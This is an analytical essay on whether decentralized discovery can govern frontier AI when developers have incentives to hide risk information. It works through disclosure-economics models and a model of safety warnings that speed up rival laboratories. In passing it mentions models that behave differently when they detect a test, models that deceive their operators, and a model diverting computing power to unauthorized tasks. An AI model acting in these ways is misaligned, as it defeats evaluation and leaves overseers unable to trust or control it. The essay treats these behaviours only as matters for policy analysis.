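# Incentives to Conceal AI Risk Information and Their Effect on Decentralized Discovery

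## Decentralized discovery and the risk information it needs

The companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are usually the first to learn what their systems can do and how those systems fail. They also have reasons to withhold this information. It could help rivals, alarm customers, or be used as evidence in lawsuits against the company.

That silence bears on a wider dispute about how societies should handle the arrival of advanced AI. Some people would rely on many independent actors who try things, watch what happens and adjust, because no central planner could gather the knowledge those actors collectively hold. Critics answer that some of the most important knowledge never leaves the organization where it arose.

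*Risk information* is evidence about what an AI system can do, how it fails, or what harm or near-harm it has caused. Examples include a test result showing that a model can plan a cyberattack and the log of an experiment that nearly caused harm. *Decentralized discovery* is the process by which many actors learn what works and what is dangerous through their separate trials, errors and reactions, without central direction. A *decentralist* would leave the transition to advanced AI mainly to decentralized discovery, within general rules. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

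### Hayek on scattered knowledge

The decentralist view comes from an argument about economic planning. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that a planning board with enough information could direct an entire economy. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could have that information. He granted that finding the best allocation would be a problem of pure logic for someone who already knew every person's preferences and every available resource and technique, but nobody does. This knowledge is scattered among people who each know something about a particular place and moment, such as the shipper who makes a living from tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey it to a central office, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and the decision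 may depend on those differences. Hayek would therefore leave the decision to the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, though, and Hayek argued that he can get the information he needs from prices. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a valuable new use for the metal. The few people who know about it start buying elsewhere or bidding for more, and the price rises. Every other user of tin now has a reason to economize. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes. Hardly any of these people know why tin became scarcer, and they don't need to know.

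Information spreads through this chain without anyone having to disclose it, because whoever holds it gains by acting on it. A manufacturer who hears early about a shortage and quietly buys up stock is trying to profit from a secret, but his buying raises the price, which reveals as much of the secret as others can use. *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, by Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke in Human Progress, quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok on this point: "A price is a signal wrapped up in an incentive."

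Hayek later put more weight on knowledge that nobody has yet. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), he described competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown, or at least unused. He pointed out that it would be absurd to hold a sporting contest or an examination if we knew the winner in advance. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, finds two claims in this tradition, one about using the knowledge that society already contains and one about creating more of it. The Walkman is an example of the second. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Sony's surveys kept finding no demand for a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched one anyway in 1979, and only the launch could have shown that he was right.

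Hayek thought that markets coordinate people's plans largely by disappointing their expectations. A firm that guesses wrong loses money and changes course. He compared this process to negative feedback, the principle on which a thermostat operates. He also conceded that because we use competition where we do not know the facts, we cannot check afterwards how many of the relevant facts it found. We can test only whether societies that rely on competition do better than societies that do not. Hayek thought history had settled that question, but there is no comparable history for advanced AI.

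AI may weaken Hayek's 1945 argument for decentralization. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a business with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain. If the managers' local knowledge cannot be recorded and passed on, the business does best when they own the shops and ovens, because a manager with her own shop to fall back on puts more effort into learning the neighbourhood's tastes. Once AI can record and share that knowledge, headquarters can own everything and exploit the connections between the shops. Central ownership is then better if joint direction multiplies the marginal value of a manager's effort by more than 1 + 3α, where α is the share of that value she could realize alone. The Cosmos Institute essay disputes this conclusion, arguing that much economic knowledge comes into being only when an entrepreneur takes a risk,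 so it could not have been recorded beforehand. Both arguments concern knowledge that is hard to collect, and neither covers recorded evidence that someone declines to share.

### The decentralist case for AI

Some writers apply Hayek's ideas to AI largely unchanged. Adam Thierer, in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, sees the old debate over planning recurring in current arguments over alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in keeping with human goals and values. He asks whose values these systems should follow, and on whose authority. The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues for spreading AI capabilities widely and regards concentrated power as a greater risk than a world of many models.

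The Cosmos Institute's essay *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* explains the mechanism more fully. Developers try different approaches in parallel. Users, money and talent move away from the ones that fail, and other developers copy the ones that succeed. A central project runs fewer experiments and judges them by what its leaders notice and value, and if it fails, the whole effort fails at once. The essay also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that because people, including experts, are so often wrong, a system needs constant outside challenge to avoid entrenching its mistakes. It favours institutions that have feedback (profit and loss, peer review), let people leave, and operate under a few general rules, such as property, contract and tort law.

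Applied to safety, decentralized discovery means releasing a model, observing its faults, and correcting them. Users find faults that the developer did not foresee, critics publish them, and competitors check their own products for the same faults. This happens at many companies at once, without anyone having listed the dangers beforehand. The idea is appealing, and it describes ordinary software fairly accurately.

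The Cosmos Institute favors decentralized decisions about how AI is deployed, but it makes an exception for some of the gravest dangers. *When Decentralization Fails* would hand most questions about the use of AI to bodies whose members already have the expertise, so that oncologists, for example, would govern AI in cancer medicine. But it says two matters need coordination by a state or between states: thresholds for certain dangerous capabilities, and the security of frontier model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. It also concedes that no arrangement among users can undo the concentration of frontier development in a handful of companies.

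Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are decentralists only up to a point. They regard advanced AI as transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in capabilities. Two of the three had already argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. In the later piece they predict that highly capable models will remain widely available, so they want defences beyond alignment and non-proliferation, above all resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A decentralist could agree with all of this, and with their refusal to make safety depend on controlling a few models. But they also call for dramatic institutional change, criticize people who treat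 existing professions and rules as fixed, and do not propose to leave the rest to the market. They say that adaptation will require evidence about AI's progress and impacts, so their programme needs risk information as much as the Cosmos Institute's does.

### How a danger becomes a lesson

A hypothetical case shows what decentralized discovery requires. A hospital adopts an AI tool that suggests chemotherapy doses, and the tool makes errors for patients with an uncommon kidney condition. The danger appears when the tool suggests too high a dose, and an oncologist who knows the patient notices that the figure looks wrong. She shares the evidence with the vendor and her colleagues, and perhaps writes to a journal. Others then adapt. The vendor repairs the tool, other hospitals add a check, and a rival company tests its own product for the same fault. The Cosmos Institute lists further reactions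 that need no legislation: a licensing body can refuse to certify practices that rely on the tool, a malpractice insurer can charge more, and a procurement officer can decline to buy it.

Every step depends on the one before it. People can't learn from a fault until someone notices it, and if that person keeps it to herself, only she learns from it.

The oncologist's case goes well because she is close to the harm and gains nothing by hiding the vendor's mistake. The same is true of the fisheries and irrigation systems that the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied, on which the Cosmos Institute models its proposals. The people who monitored the shared resource also used it and bore the consequences of its misuse, and they monitored it during their daily work.

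Frontier AI often lacks this arrangement. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes experiments in the summer of 2026 that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The developers had not yet released the models involved, so the sequence of release, observation and correction had not begun, and no customer could have noticed a fault beforehand. A victim can see that it has been attacked, but the company that ran the experiment holds the fullest record of what the model did and what its operators had told it to do. A frontier developer's testing department somewhat resembles Salomon's House, which the Cosmos Institute describes at the start of its essay on the limits of decentralization. The members of this imaginary college, from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*,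 experiment in secret and decide among themselves which findings to share with the sovereign.

Prices are a poor substitute for reports in such cases. When tin runs short, the people who want tin feel the shortage and bid. When an AI system harms a stranger, the stranger was no party to the sale, and the price of the system need not move. Economists call a cost of this kind an externality. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use a standard formula for what an uncertain AI investment is worth to a cautious investor:

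RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) the standard deviation of the possible returns, and λ how strongly the investor dislikes uncertainty. E(X) is a private return, so it excludes externalities unless someone deliberately includes them. If a project has an expected return of $100 million with a standard deviation of $40 million, and λ is 0.5, the investor values it at $80 million. If the project will also do an expected $60 million of harm to people who will never sue, the investor still values it at $80 million. Including that harm, with the same standard deviation, would lower the value to $20 million.

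Decentralists are right that insurance and liability can make prices reflect some of the harm. Tomei and colleagues place their hopes in insurers, auditors, procurement officers and investors. They cite commercial property, where higher premiums in disaster-prone areas led owners to fit new roofs and make other improvements. An insurer can send someone to inspect a roof, but it cannot price an AI fault that nobody has disclosed. For AI, Tomei and colleagues therefore make disclosure the foundation of all four mechanisms.

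### Two ways for knowledge to go missing

The *knowledge problem* is that relevant knowledge is dispersed, local or unspoken, so no one person or office can collect it all, even if everyone is willing to help.

The *incentive problem* occurs when people who know the right thing to do or say benefit from not doing or saying it. It can occur even when one person has all the relevant knowledge written down.

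The distinction between information and incentives goes back to the planning debate. Hayek's mentor Ludwig von Mises had complained both that socialist planners lacked information and that socialism lacked incentives. According to Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Hayek went further, arguing that planners could not get the information even if incentives were not a problem. Hayek still considered incentives. His 1945 article asks how to provide "inducements" that lead individuals to do what is desirable without being told to, and the price of tin is one such inducement. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, the economist Daron Acemoglu gives an example in which the problem was motive rather than information. He argues that Stalin had sufficient information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the Ukrainian famine of the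 early 1930s was not the result of a miscalculation.

The two problems are clearly distinct in some cases, though philosophers and economists can dispute whether they always are. For example, an engineer may have a test result and know who needs to see it, but her employer is better off if she does not send it. Hayek's shipper informs the market when he profits by acting on what he knows, whereas an AI company can act on what it knows by quietly repairing its own model, so nobody else learns that the model had a flaw.

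### The argument from concealment

A *designed endgame* is a plan that specifies in advance how the transition to advanced AI should end, for instance with only one international project allowed to build the most powerful systems. Of the proposals that Thierer attacks, nationalization of the leading companies and a moratorium under a global treaty come closest to one. A licensing regime regulates steps during the transition without specifying how it should end.

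Any proposal for a designed endgame faces Hayek's objection that its designers are unlikely to know enough. Its proponents can reply that concealment creates the same problem for decentralized discovery. If the people with the most important evidence keep it to themselves, the decentralized process also lacks the knowledge it needs, and adding more participants will not help while those people stay silent.

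1. Decentralized discovery can correct a danger only if risk information reaches people who are able to act on it.
2. Frontier developers hold much of the important risk information, and some of it nobody else holds.
3. Frontier developers often gain by withholding risk information.
4. Therefore decentralized discovery about advanced AI works worse than its advocates suppose.

Discovery needs shared information almost by definition, given what the loop consists of, but how much it needs and how soon are empirical questions. The claims about what information developers hold and what they gain by staying silent are entirely empirical, and could be true of one kind of evidence but false of another. For example, a company may have strong reasons to hide an embarrassing accident but no reason to hide a flaw that it needs its customers to patch. The size of the loss in the conclusion is also empirical,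 and Hayek's point about unknown facts makes it hard to measure, since nobody can count warnings that were never given.

The argument also has a gap, because a developer that gains from silence may disclose a risk anyway or fail to keep it secret. Employees talk, outsiders test released models, and a conspicuous silence might itself make customers wary. The conclusion follows only if these other routes are weak.

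Even a sound version of this argument would not justify a designed endgame. Hayek held that the market should be judged against what other available methods could achieve, and by that standard its critics would need to show that a central body would conceal less. Matthew Petti makes nearly the opposite charge in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), blaming the fear of superintelligence for decisions that leave AI less transparent and more consolidated. MacCarthy and Beier draw a more modest conclusion from the summer's incidents and ask policymakers to oversee research protocols for AI development. Acemoglu thinks that a believer in decentralization may now have to embrace regulation to keep it, because the leading AI companies are themselves in the business of centralizing information.

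## Where risk information is stopped, and why silence does not expose it

A company that wants to keep a danger from being recognized can hide a test result, avoid running the test, or cast doubt on the result once people have seen it. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four aspects of risk information that AI developers can influence: its generation, visibility, perceived credibility and acknowledgment.

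*Generation* concerns what research happens and how. AI companies do a large fraction of AI safety research, as AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* points out, so they choose many of the questions. They also set the conditions of individual tests, such as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and search a system for weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists factors that can significantly change what they find, including their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. A developer that allows few rounds and no tools may get a reassuring result without falsifying anything.

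*Visibility* is about who can see the information. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, examined 80 of these summaries and found vague and incomplete information in them. Readers can't tell whether a vague summary protects a trade secret or hides a problem.

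For *credibility*, a recent example comes from social media, where AI selects much of what users see. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, recounts a lawsuit over allegedly addictive design in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products. It compares this with cigarette executives' decision in December 1953 to call for more research instead of fighting the findings directly. AlgorithmWatch thinks AI executives follow a different strategy, built on talk of existential risk. Researchers at four universities see more continuity with older corporate tactics. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate influence in news coverage of global AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.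 News coverage is limited evidence of what companies do in private. But frontier developers who wanted to cast doubt on unwelcome findings could point to researchers' existing questions about whether red-teaming gives reproducible results.

*Acknowledgment* can be so general that it commits a company to nothing. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) found that companies often make high-level statements about AI in the "Risk Factors" section of their annual filings. Many cover the same topics, such as bias and security, but the substance varies greatly. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has repeatedly warned companies to describe AI risks to investors more accurately. If a filing just mentions "security" as a risk, customers can't tell which fault to look for.

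### What outsiders cannot see

Bengio and colleagues describe large information asymmetries between AI developers and everyone else. A developer knows what went into its training data, which safety problems its staff found while building the model, and what its tests showed. Much of this never becomes public. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of it, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but the same information also matters for safety. For example, experiments have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. An auditor who doesn't know what the data contained will find it harder to judge whether the developer filtered it this way.

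Few outsiders can afford to build a similar model and test it themselves. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Leading companies also use internal systems that are more capable than any they offer to the public. Models with downloadable weights let more researchers study capable systems, but the download does not include the developer's test records.

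*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes that companies therefore largely check their own frontier models or hire evaluators to do so. It warns that the opacity of AI development makes it difficult or impossible for others to assess whether self-reported safety claims are true.

Developers also have gaps in their own knowledge. Some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, and red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have little access or money. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low. These limits make concealment easier, because a developer's silence about a danger may mean only that it found nothing.

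### Why silence might give a firm away

Decentralists can reasonably reply that if customers treat silence as bad news, firms with favorable evidence will publish it, and customers will infer that the other firms have something to hide. Competition for customers would then expose secrets without a regulator having to ask for them.

Economists call the precise version of this argument *unravelling*, in which everyone discloses because the audience reads silence as bad news. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace it to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose each developer knows its model's safety on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and customers pay in proportion to the safety they expect. If nobody publishes anything, customers expect the average, 0.5. Developers above 0.5 then lose money by staying silent,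 so they publish their evidence. Customers infer that the remaining models lie between 0 and 0.5 and expect 0.25 from them. Now every developer above 0.25 has a reason to publish, which lowers the expectation for the rest to 0.125, and so on.

This process continues until every developer has published except one with a safety of exactly 0, which has nothing to gain. If every developer below some threshold T stayed silent, customers would expect a safety of T/2 from a silent developer, so one just below T would do better by publishing. Smith illustrates this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, observers will expect an average of 2.9 from the rest, so everyone above 2.9 will want to reveal theirs too.

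The result does not even require competitors. As Dranove and Jin explain, sceptical buyers are enough to make a monopolist disclose, which is convenient for a decentralist when a handful of companies dominate frontier AI. If the theory held in practice, a costly legal duty to disclose would be unnecessary. They list eight assumptions behind it, and these matter most for AI:

- The firm can prove what it discloses, and disclosure is free.
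- The audience knows that the firm has the evidence.
- The audience takes silence as a bad sign and punishes the firm for it, for instance by paying less.

Dranove and Jin report that unravelling often fails to occur. Restaurants, for example, usually did not show customers their hygiene reports until regulators required it. Cigarette manufacturers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though makers of less harmful cigarettes might have gained from the comparison. They were reluctant because such a disclosure makes customers think worse of the whole product category, whereas the theory assumes that customers already know how quality varies across the market. Similarly, if an AI developer disclosed evidence that its type of model is hard to control, customers might avoid every such model, including the developer's own, even if its own is the safest.

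### A firm that may have nothing to report

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers why managers withhold information that would affect their firm's price but not its future earnings. In the model, investors do not know whether a manager has any such information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. A manager with unfavorable information can therefore stay silent and look like one who has none.

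Suppose that 75 of every 100 developers have evidence about the safety of their models, and that safety again lies evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, the 25 developers with results below one third stay silent, and their average safety is one sixth. Another 25 are silent because they have no evidence, and their average safety is one half. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so they expect any silent developer to have the average safety of both groups combined, which is one third. A developer with a result of exactly one third is therefore indifferent between publishing and staying silent, while developers gain by publishing a better result or hiding a worse one.

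The general formula comes from the same reasoning. Let q be the probability that a firm holds evidence, and T the threshold below which it stays silent. Firms without evidence make up 1 − q of the market and have an average safety of 1/2. Firms that are hiding a result make up qT of the market and have an average safety of T/2. At the threshold, T must equal the average safety of all the silent firms:

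T = ((1 − q)/2 + qT²/2) / ((1 − q) + qT)

Multiplying out gives qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

T = s / (1 + s), where s = √(1 − q)

When q is 75%, s is 0.5 and T is one third. When q is 96%, s is 0.2 and T is one sixth.

| Probability that a firm holds evidence | Firms with evidence that stay silent | Silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | worst 33% | 50% |
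| 96% | worst 17% | 80% |
| 99% | worst 9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | worst 1% | 99% |

Concealment falls surprisingly slowly as customers become more certain that a developer has evidence. When customers are 96% sure, developers still hide the worst sixth of results, even though customers know that four out of five silent developers are hiding something. Customers would have to be about 99.99% sure before developers hid only the worst 1%. Hiding the worst results might be tolerable for ordinary products, but with catastrophic risks those are the results that other people most need to see.

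Higher stakes do not force more disclosure in this model. If safety ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, silence would look a hundred times worse in absolute terms, but so would the results that firms are hiding, so the same third would stay silent. Smith proves that for normally distributed values, too, the probability of disclosure does not depend on how widely the values vary. *Value creation with Dye’s disclosure option* (Ostaszewski and Gietzmann, 2008) shows that a manager who can choose how likely she is to be informed never chooses certainty, which may help explain why a firm might prefer not to test.

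Smith thinks that Dye's model suits cases like clinical trials, whose results arrive at times that outsiders cannot predict. AI accidents fit this description well. The model fits less well when a developer has announced that it will run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Outsiders then expect a result, so a developer that stays silent needs a reason other than having nothing to report.

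### A small cost of disclosure

A firm may stay silent because disclosure is costly. In a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, everyone knows that the firm has the evidence, but publishing it costs an amount c, which could be the expense of producing and verifying the evidence or the damage done when a rival learns of it.

A firm at the threshold receives T − c if it publishes. If it stays silent, it receives the average value of the silent firms, T/2. Setting these equal gives

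T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

At a cost of 0.1, the bottom 20% of developers by safety therefore stay silent. A developer with a safety of 0.2 would keep 0.1 after paying to publish, which is the same value customers would expect from it if it said nothing. At a cost of 0.25 the bottom half would stay silent, and at 0.5 nobody would publish.

Uncertainty about who has evidence makes this worse. If developers hold evidence with probability 75% and also face a cost of 0.1, the same method gives a threshold of about 0.44. Of the developers with evidence, 20% stay silent with the cost alone, 33% with the uncertainty alone, and about 44% with both.

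The cost of disclosure may also shrink with time. Zhu's lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper suggest that the disclosure threshold falls as this cost does, which could help explain why firms report some accounting figures late. Similarly, an AI developer might publish a warning only after its competitors have caught up and the secret has lost its value.

In the pure cost model, customers correctly expect an average safety of 0.1 from the silent firms and pay them accordingly, so silence does expose the firms as a group. But customers don't learn which firm has the worst result or what the problem is. Hayek's users of tin could economize without knowing why tin had become scarce, because the higher price was all they needed, but a hospital that pays less for a suspect dosing tool still doesn't know which patients are in danger. Even complete unravelling would be of limited use if firms disclosed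 only a safety score, since other developers need the details of a fault to look for it in their own models.

These thresholds illustrate a mechanism and should not be used as forecasts. Real managers disclose bad news more often than such models can explain, according to a 2020 analysis by Jeremy Bertomeu, Iván Marinovic and Paul Ma that Smith cites. The models assume that managers care only about their firm's short-term price, but Smith suggests that managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit over late disclosure. Some AI developers presumably have similar motives.

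### Customers who do not bear the harm

All these calculations assume an audience that interprets silence correctly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that assumption in a laboratory game. One player had private information and could disclose it to another, who had to guess what it was. Informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many guessers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. Customers can get such feedback about a restaurant by eating there a few times, but they can't learn this way to distrust a developer that is silent about a catastrophic risk, because the catastrophe may never have happened before.

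A perfectly sceptical customer may also have little reason to care about a hidden risk. Suppose a software company suspects its AI supplier of hiding evidence that a model could help someone attack a power grid. If the model writes good code, the company may keep buying it, because the victims of such an attack would mostly be other people. Bengio and colleagues note that many potential AI harms fall on third parties, such as people whose likeness someone uses to make sexual images without their consent.

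Verrecchia's condition can be extended to cover this case. Suppose that customers reduce what they pay by only a fraction k of the expected harm, because the rest falls on strangers. A firm at the threshold then gains k(T − T/2) by publishing, and still pays c. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

T = 2c/k

With a cost of 0.1, the bottom 20% of firms stay silent if customers bear all the harm, as before. If customers bear half of it, the bottom 40% stay silent. If they bear a fifth, T reaches 1 and no firm publishes.

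This result depends on the cost of disclosure. If disclosure cost nothing and everyone knew that the firms had evidence, even slightly concerned customers would set off unravelling. When k is zero, there is no penalty for silence. Catastrophic risks come close to that case because most of the people who would suffer are not customers, so they cannot respond by no longer buying the product.

Customers may even want the dangerous capability. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers, so a worrying test result can also attract customers. This violates another assumption that Dranove and Jin list, that products differ along a single, well-defined dimension of quality. A developer could publicize its model's ability to find flaws and leave out how easily users can get around the safeguards.

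Investors are another audience, and they have money at stake. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, ask which AI risk events are already "material" to investors, or important enough that companies should disclose them. Disclosure on that basis could reveal a good deal about lawsuits, fines and lost customers, but it would reveal less about harm to strangers, an externality that investors can usually ignore.

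### What an outside body could restore

An outside body could make some of these assumptions hold, and the easiest may be that the audience knows a firm has evidence. A regulator or an industry association could keep a public register of the dangerous-capability evaluations that developers run, listing the date and subject of each test but not its result. A developer on the register could no longer pretend to have no evidence. In Dye's model, this raises q to 1 and lowers the threshold to 0. However, the table shows how complete the register would have to be. A developer could also avoid an entry by not running the test, so someone else might have to commission it.

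An outside body could also lower the cost of disclosure, for example by checking the evidence itself and setting a common format. In Verrecchia's model, cutting the cost from 0.1 to 0.02 would reduce the share of silent firms from 20% to 4%. Firms would still bear the part of the cost that comes from informing rivals.

The reliability of an examination depends heavily on who chooses the examiner. Dranove and Jin describe how bond issuers select and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which may encourage generous ratings. Even if examiners are honest, a firm can mislead the public by hiring several and publishing only the best result. An examiner's concern for its reputation is not a dependable safeguard either. One theoretical study that Dranove and Jin discuss found that reputation keeps rating agencies honest only if a large share of their income comes from rating simple assets, and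 frontier models are complex. Having someone other than the developer choose and pay the examiner would avoid part of this problem. Ezell and Bucknall include moving risk assessment outside the company among their seven categories of policy options.

Better information can also improve scepticism. In an earlier version of the laboratory study, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found that players guessed undisclosed results more accurately when they could see how often players with each quality score had disclosed it. A body with access to AI test results could publish similar figures without naming developers, such as the share of worrying evaluations that developers had made public. Those figures would be hard to keep anonymous because there are only a few frontier developers.

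Publicity does not change who bears the harm, so it gives indifferent customers no reason to punish silence. Pressure on the developer would have to come from liability, penalties or some other source. Even under a legal duty to disclose, firms may weigh the penalty against the chance of detection, as Dye (2013) assumes in a later model. A register also works only for planned tests. If a model unexpectedly does something dangerous inside a company, outsiders have no entry to ask about, and the company's silence looks the same as if nothing had happened.

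## Commercial secrecy and warnings that help competitors

In Verrecchia's model, the harm from informing a rival is a fixed sum that the firm knows before it decides whether to publish. A frontier developer can't know the harm in advance because it depends on how the rival reacts. A hospital that reads a warning about a dangerous AI model will look for ways to protect itself, but a competing developer may decide that it has fallen behind and needs to hurry.

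### What a rival can learn from a warning

A competitor who reads a warning about a capability learns that the capability exists, which is useful because researchers can waste years on a goal that turns out to be unreachable. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. OpenAI reports that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

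A detailed warning may also show how the developer achieved the capability. A full test report can describe the tools the AI had, the instructions that brought out its best performance and the computing power it used. Even a report that omits these details gives competitors a clue about who is ahead, since dangerous capabilities appear more often in advanced projects.

Only some information about AI risk is a trade secret in the ordinary sense. US law roughly protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's training recipe fits that description well. Evidence that the finished model can break into a hospital's network is a different kind of information, and the developer can share it with the hospital without revealing the recipe. Similarly, a car maker can admit that a brake fails without publishing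 its engine design.

Safety information and commercially valuable information sometimes overlap. A rival may want to copy an evaluator's prompts, and some techniques for making models safer also make them more useful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as safety research and then helped make chatbots a commercial success. But if a developer claimed that a whole incident log was a trade secret, it would be reasonable to ask which entries a rival could use to build something.

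### Safety research that companies keep to themselves

Developers also withhold safety research, which often contains risk information. For example, a paper on how to stop a model from deceiving its operators normally starts with evidence that the model deceives them.

Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told them the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival products. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work remained unpublished.

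AI developers may also have non-commercial reasons for not publishing a result. Many internal results are too small to justify the time it takes to write a paper, which probably explains most of the unpublished work. Publishing other results would help people get around a model's safeguards.

Companies still have a commercial reason to keep safety techniques secret. A company that sells to businesses can advertise a model that reliably does what it is told, and the technique behind that reliability is worth more if competitors lack it. If the company does not share it, competitors build powerful models without it, and outside researchers spend money rediscovering it. Similarly, Sandhaus and colleagues studied in 2025 why self-driving car companies rarely share crash data and found that some regard safety knowledge as a competitive edge.

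A company would gain little advantage over competitors by keeping secret a technique that only lowered the chance of a worldwide catastrophe, because customers bear that risk whichever supplier they choose. But many techniques also benefit the supplier's own customers directly. For example, a model's diversion of computing power to unauthorized tasks may be a warning of much worse behaviour, and it also raises the customer's bill.

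Some knowledge spreads anyway, because researchers talk to one another and change jobs. This probably helps companies in the same city more than developers on another continent.

### Ding's model of warnings and pursuit

A developer that removed every trade secret from a warning would still reveal something about its progress. Ding's model isolates that effect using two competing laboratories, A and B, and a group of defenders who can protect themselves if someone warns them.

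Laboratory A has just evaluated an AI system. It knows whether the evaluation produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, and whether its own research is "advanced", meaning that it has a valuable lead that competitor B could still close. A can publish a warning only if it has evidence, and it can stay silent even then. The warning proves that the danger is real but contains no benchmark scores or technical methods.

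Defenders who see a warning take precautions, such as fixing software. Laboratory B also sees the warning and either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, for example by starting a training run earlier.

B's gain from accelerating after a warning is

v − c − h

where v is the value of catching up with A, c is the cost of accelerating, and h is the extra risk to B of rushing when the danger is real. In Ding's numerical example, v is 10 if A is advanced and 0 if it is not, and c and h are both 3. B therefore gains 4 by accelerating if A is advanced and loses 6 if it is not. It breaks even when there is a 60% chance that A is advanced.

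A's gain from warning is

b − k − Kx

Here b is A's benefit from reporting, including its own benefit from a lower risk of accidents and any outside reward. The cost of preparing the warning, k, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 12 across laboratories. B accelerates with probability x, and K is A's loss if it does. K is 3 for an advanced laboratory, which has more to lose, and 1 for any other.

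A laboratory with evidence of danger warns if its cost k is below b − Kx, so the share of these laboratories that warn is (b − Kx)/12. The example also assumes that 20% of evaluations produce such evidence and that 70% of the laboratories with it are advanced.

Suppose b is 4 and B never accelerates after a warning. Advanced laboratories and others would then warn at the same rate, so 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories. That is above B's break-even point of 60%, so B would want to accelerate after every warning.

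But if B always accelerated, only 8% of advanced laboratories with evidence would warn, compared with 25% of the others. Advanced laboratories would then send just 44% of the warnings, and B would lose by accelerating. The only stable outcome is for B to accelerate some of the time, at the rate that makes exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories:

0.7(4 − 3x) / [0.7(4 − 3x) + 0.3(4 − x)] = 0.6

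The solution is x = 0.6061, so a warning triggers pursuit 60.61% of the time, which is close to the 60% break-even point only by coincidence. At that rate, 18.18% of advanced laboratories with evidence warn, compared with 28.28% of the others.

In 1,000 evaluations, 200 would produce evidence of danger, 140 of them at advanced laboratories. The laboratories would warn in about 25 of those 140 cases and 17 of the other 60. Even if two laboratories had identical evidence and faced the same cost of 3, it could be that only the less advanced one would warn. This is a problem for decentralized discovery because the laboratories most likely to find a new danger also have the most to lose by disclosing it.

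Ding chose these numbers to illustrate a mechanism. They come from a model, and nobody has measured how often real developers suppress warnings or how often real warnings make rivals speed up.

### Why paying for warnings can increase accidents

Ding's model shows how rewarding laboratories for warnings could backfire, even if too few laboratories warn. In the example, the precautions that follow a warning reduce the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, while acceleration by B raises it by 4. A warning therefore lowers the overall probability of an accident only if B accelerates less than 75% of the time.

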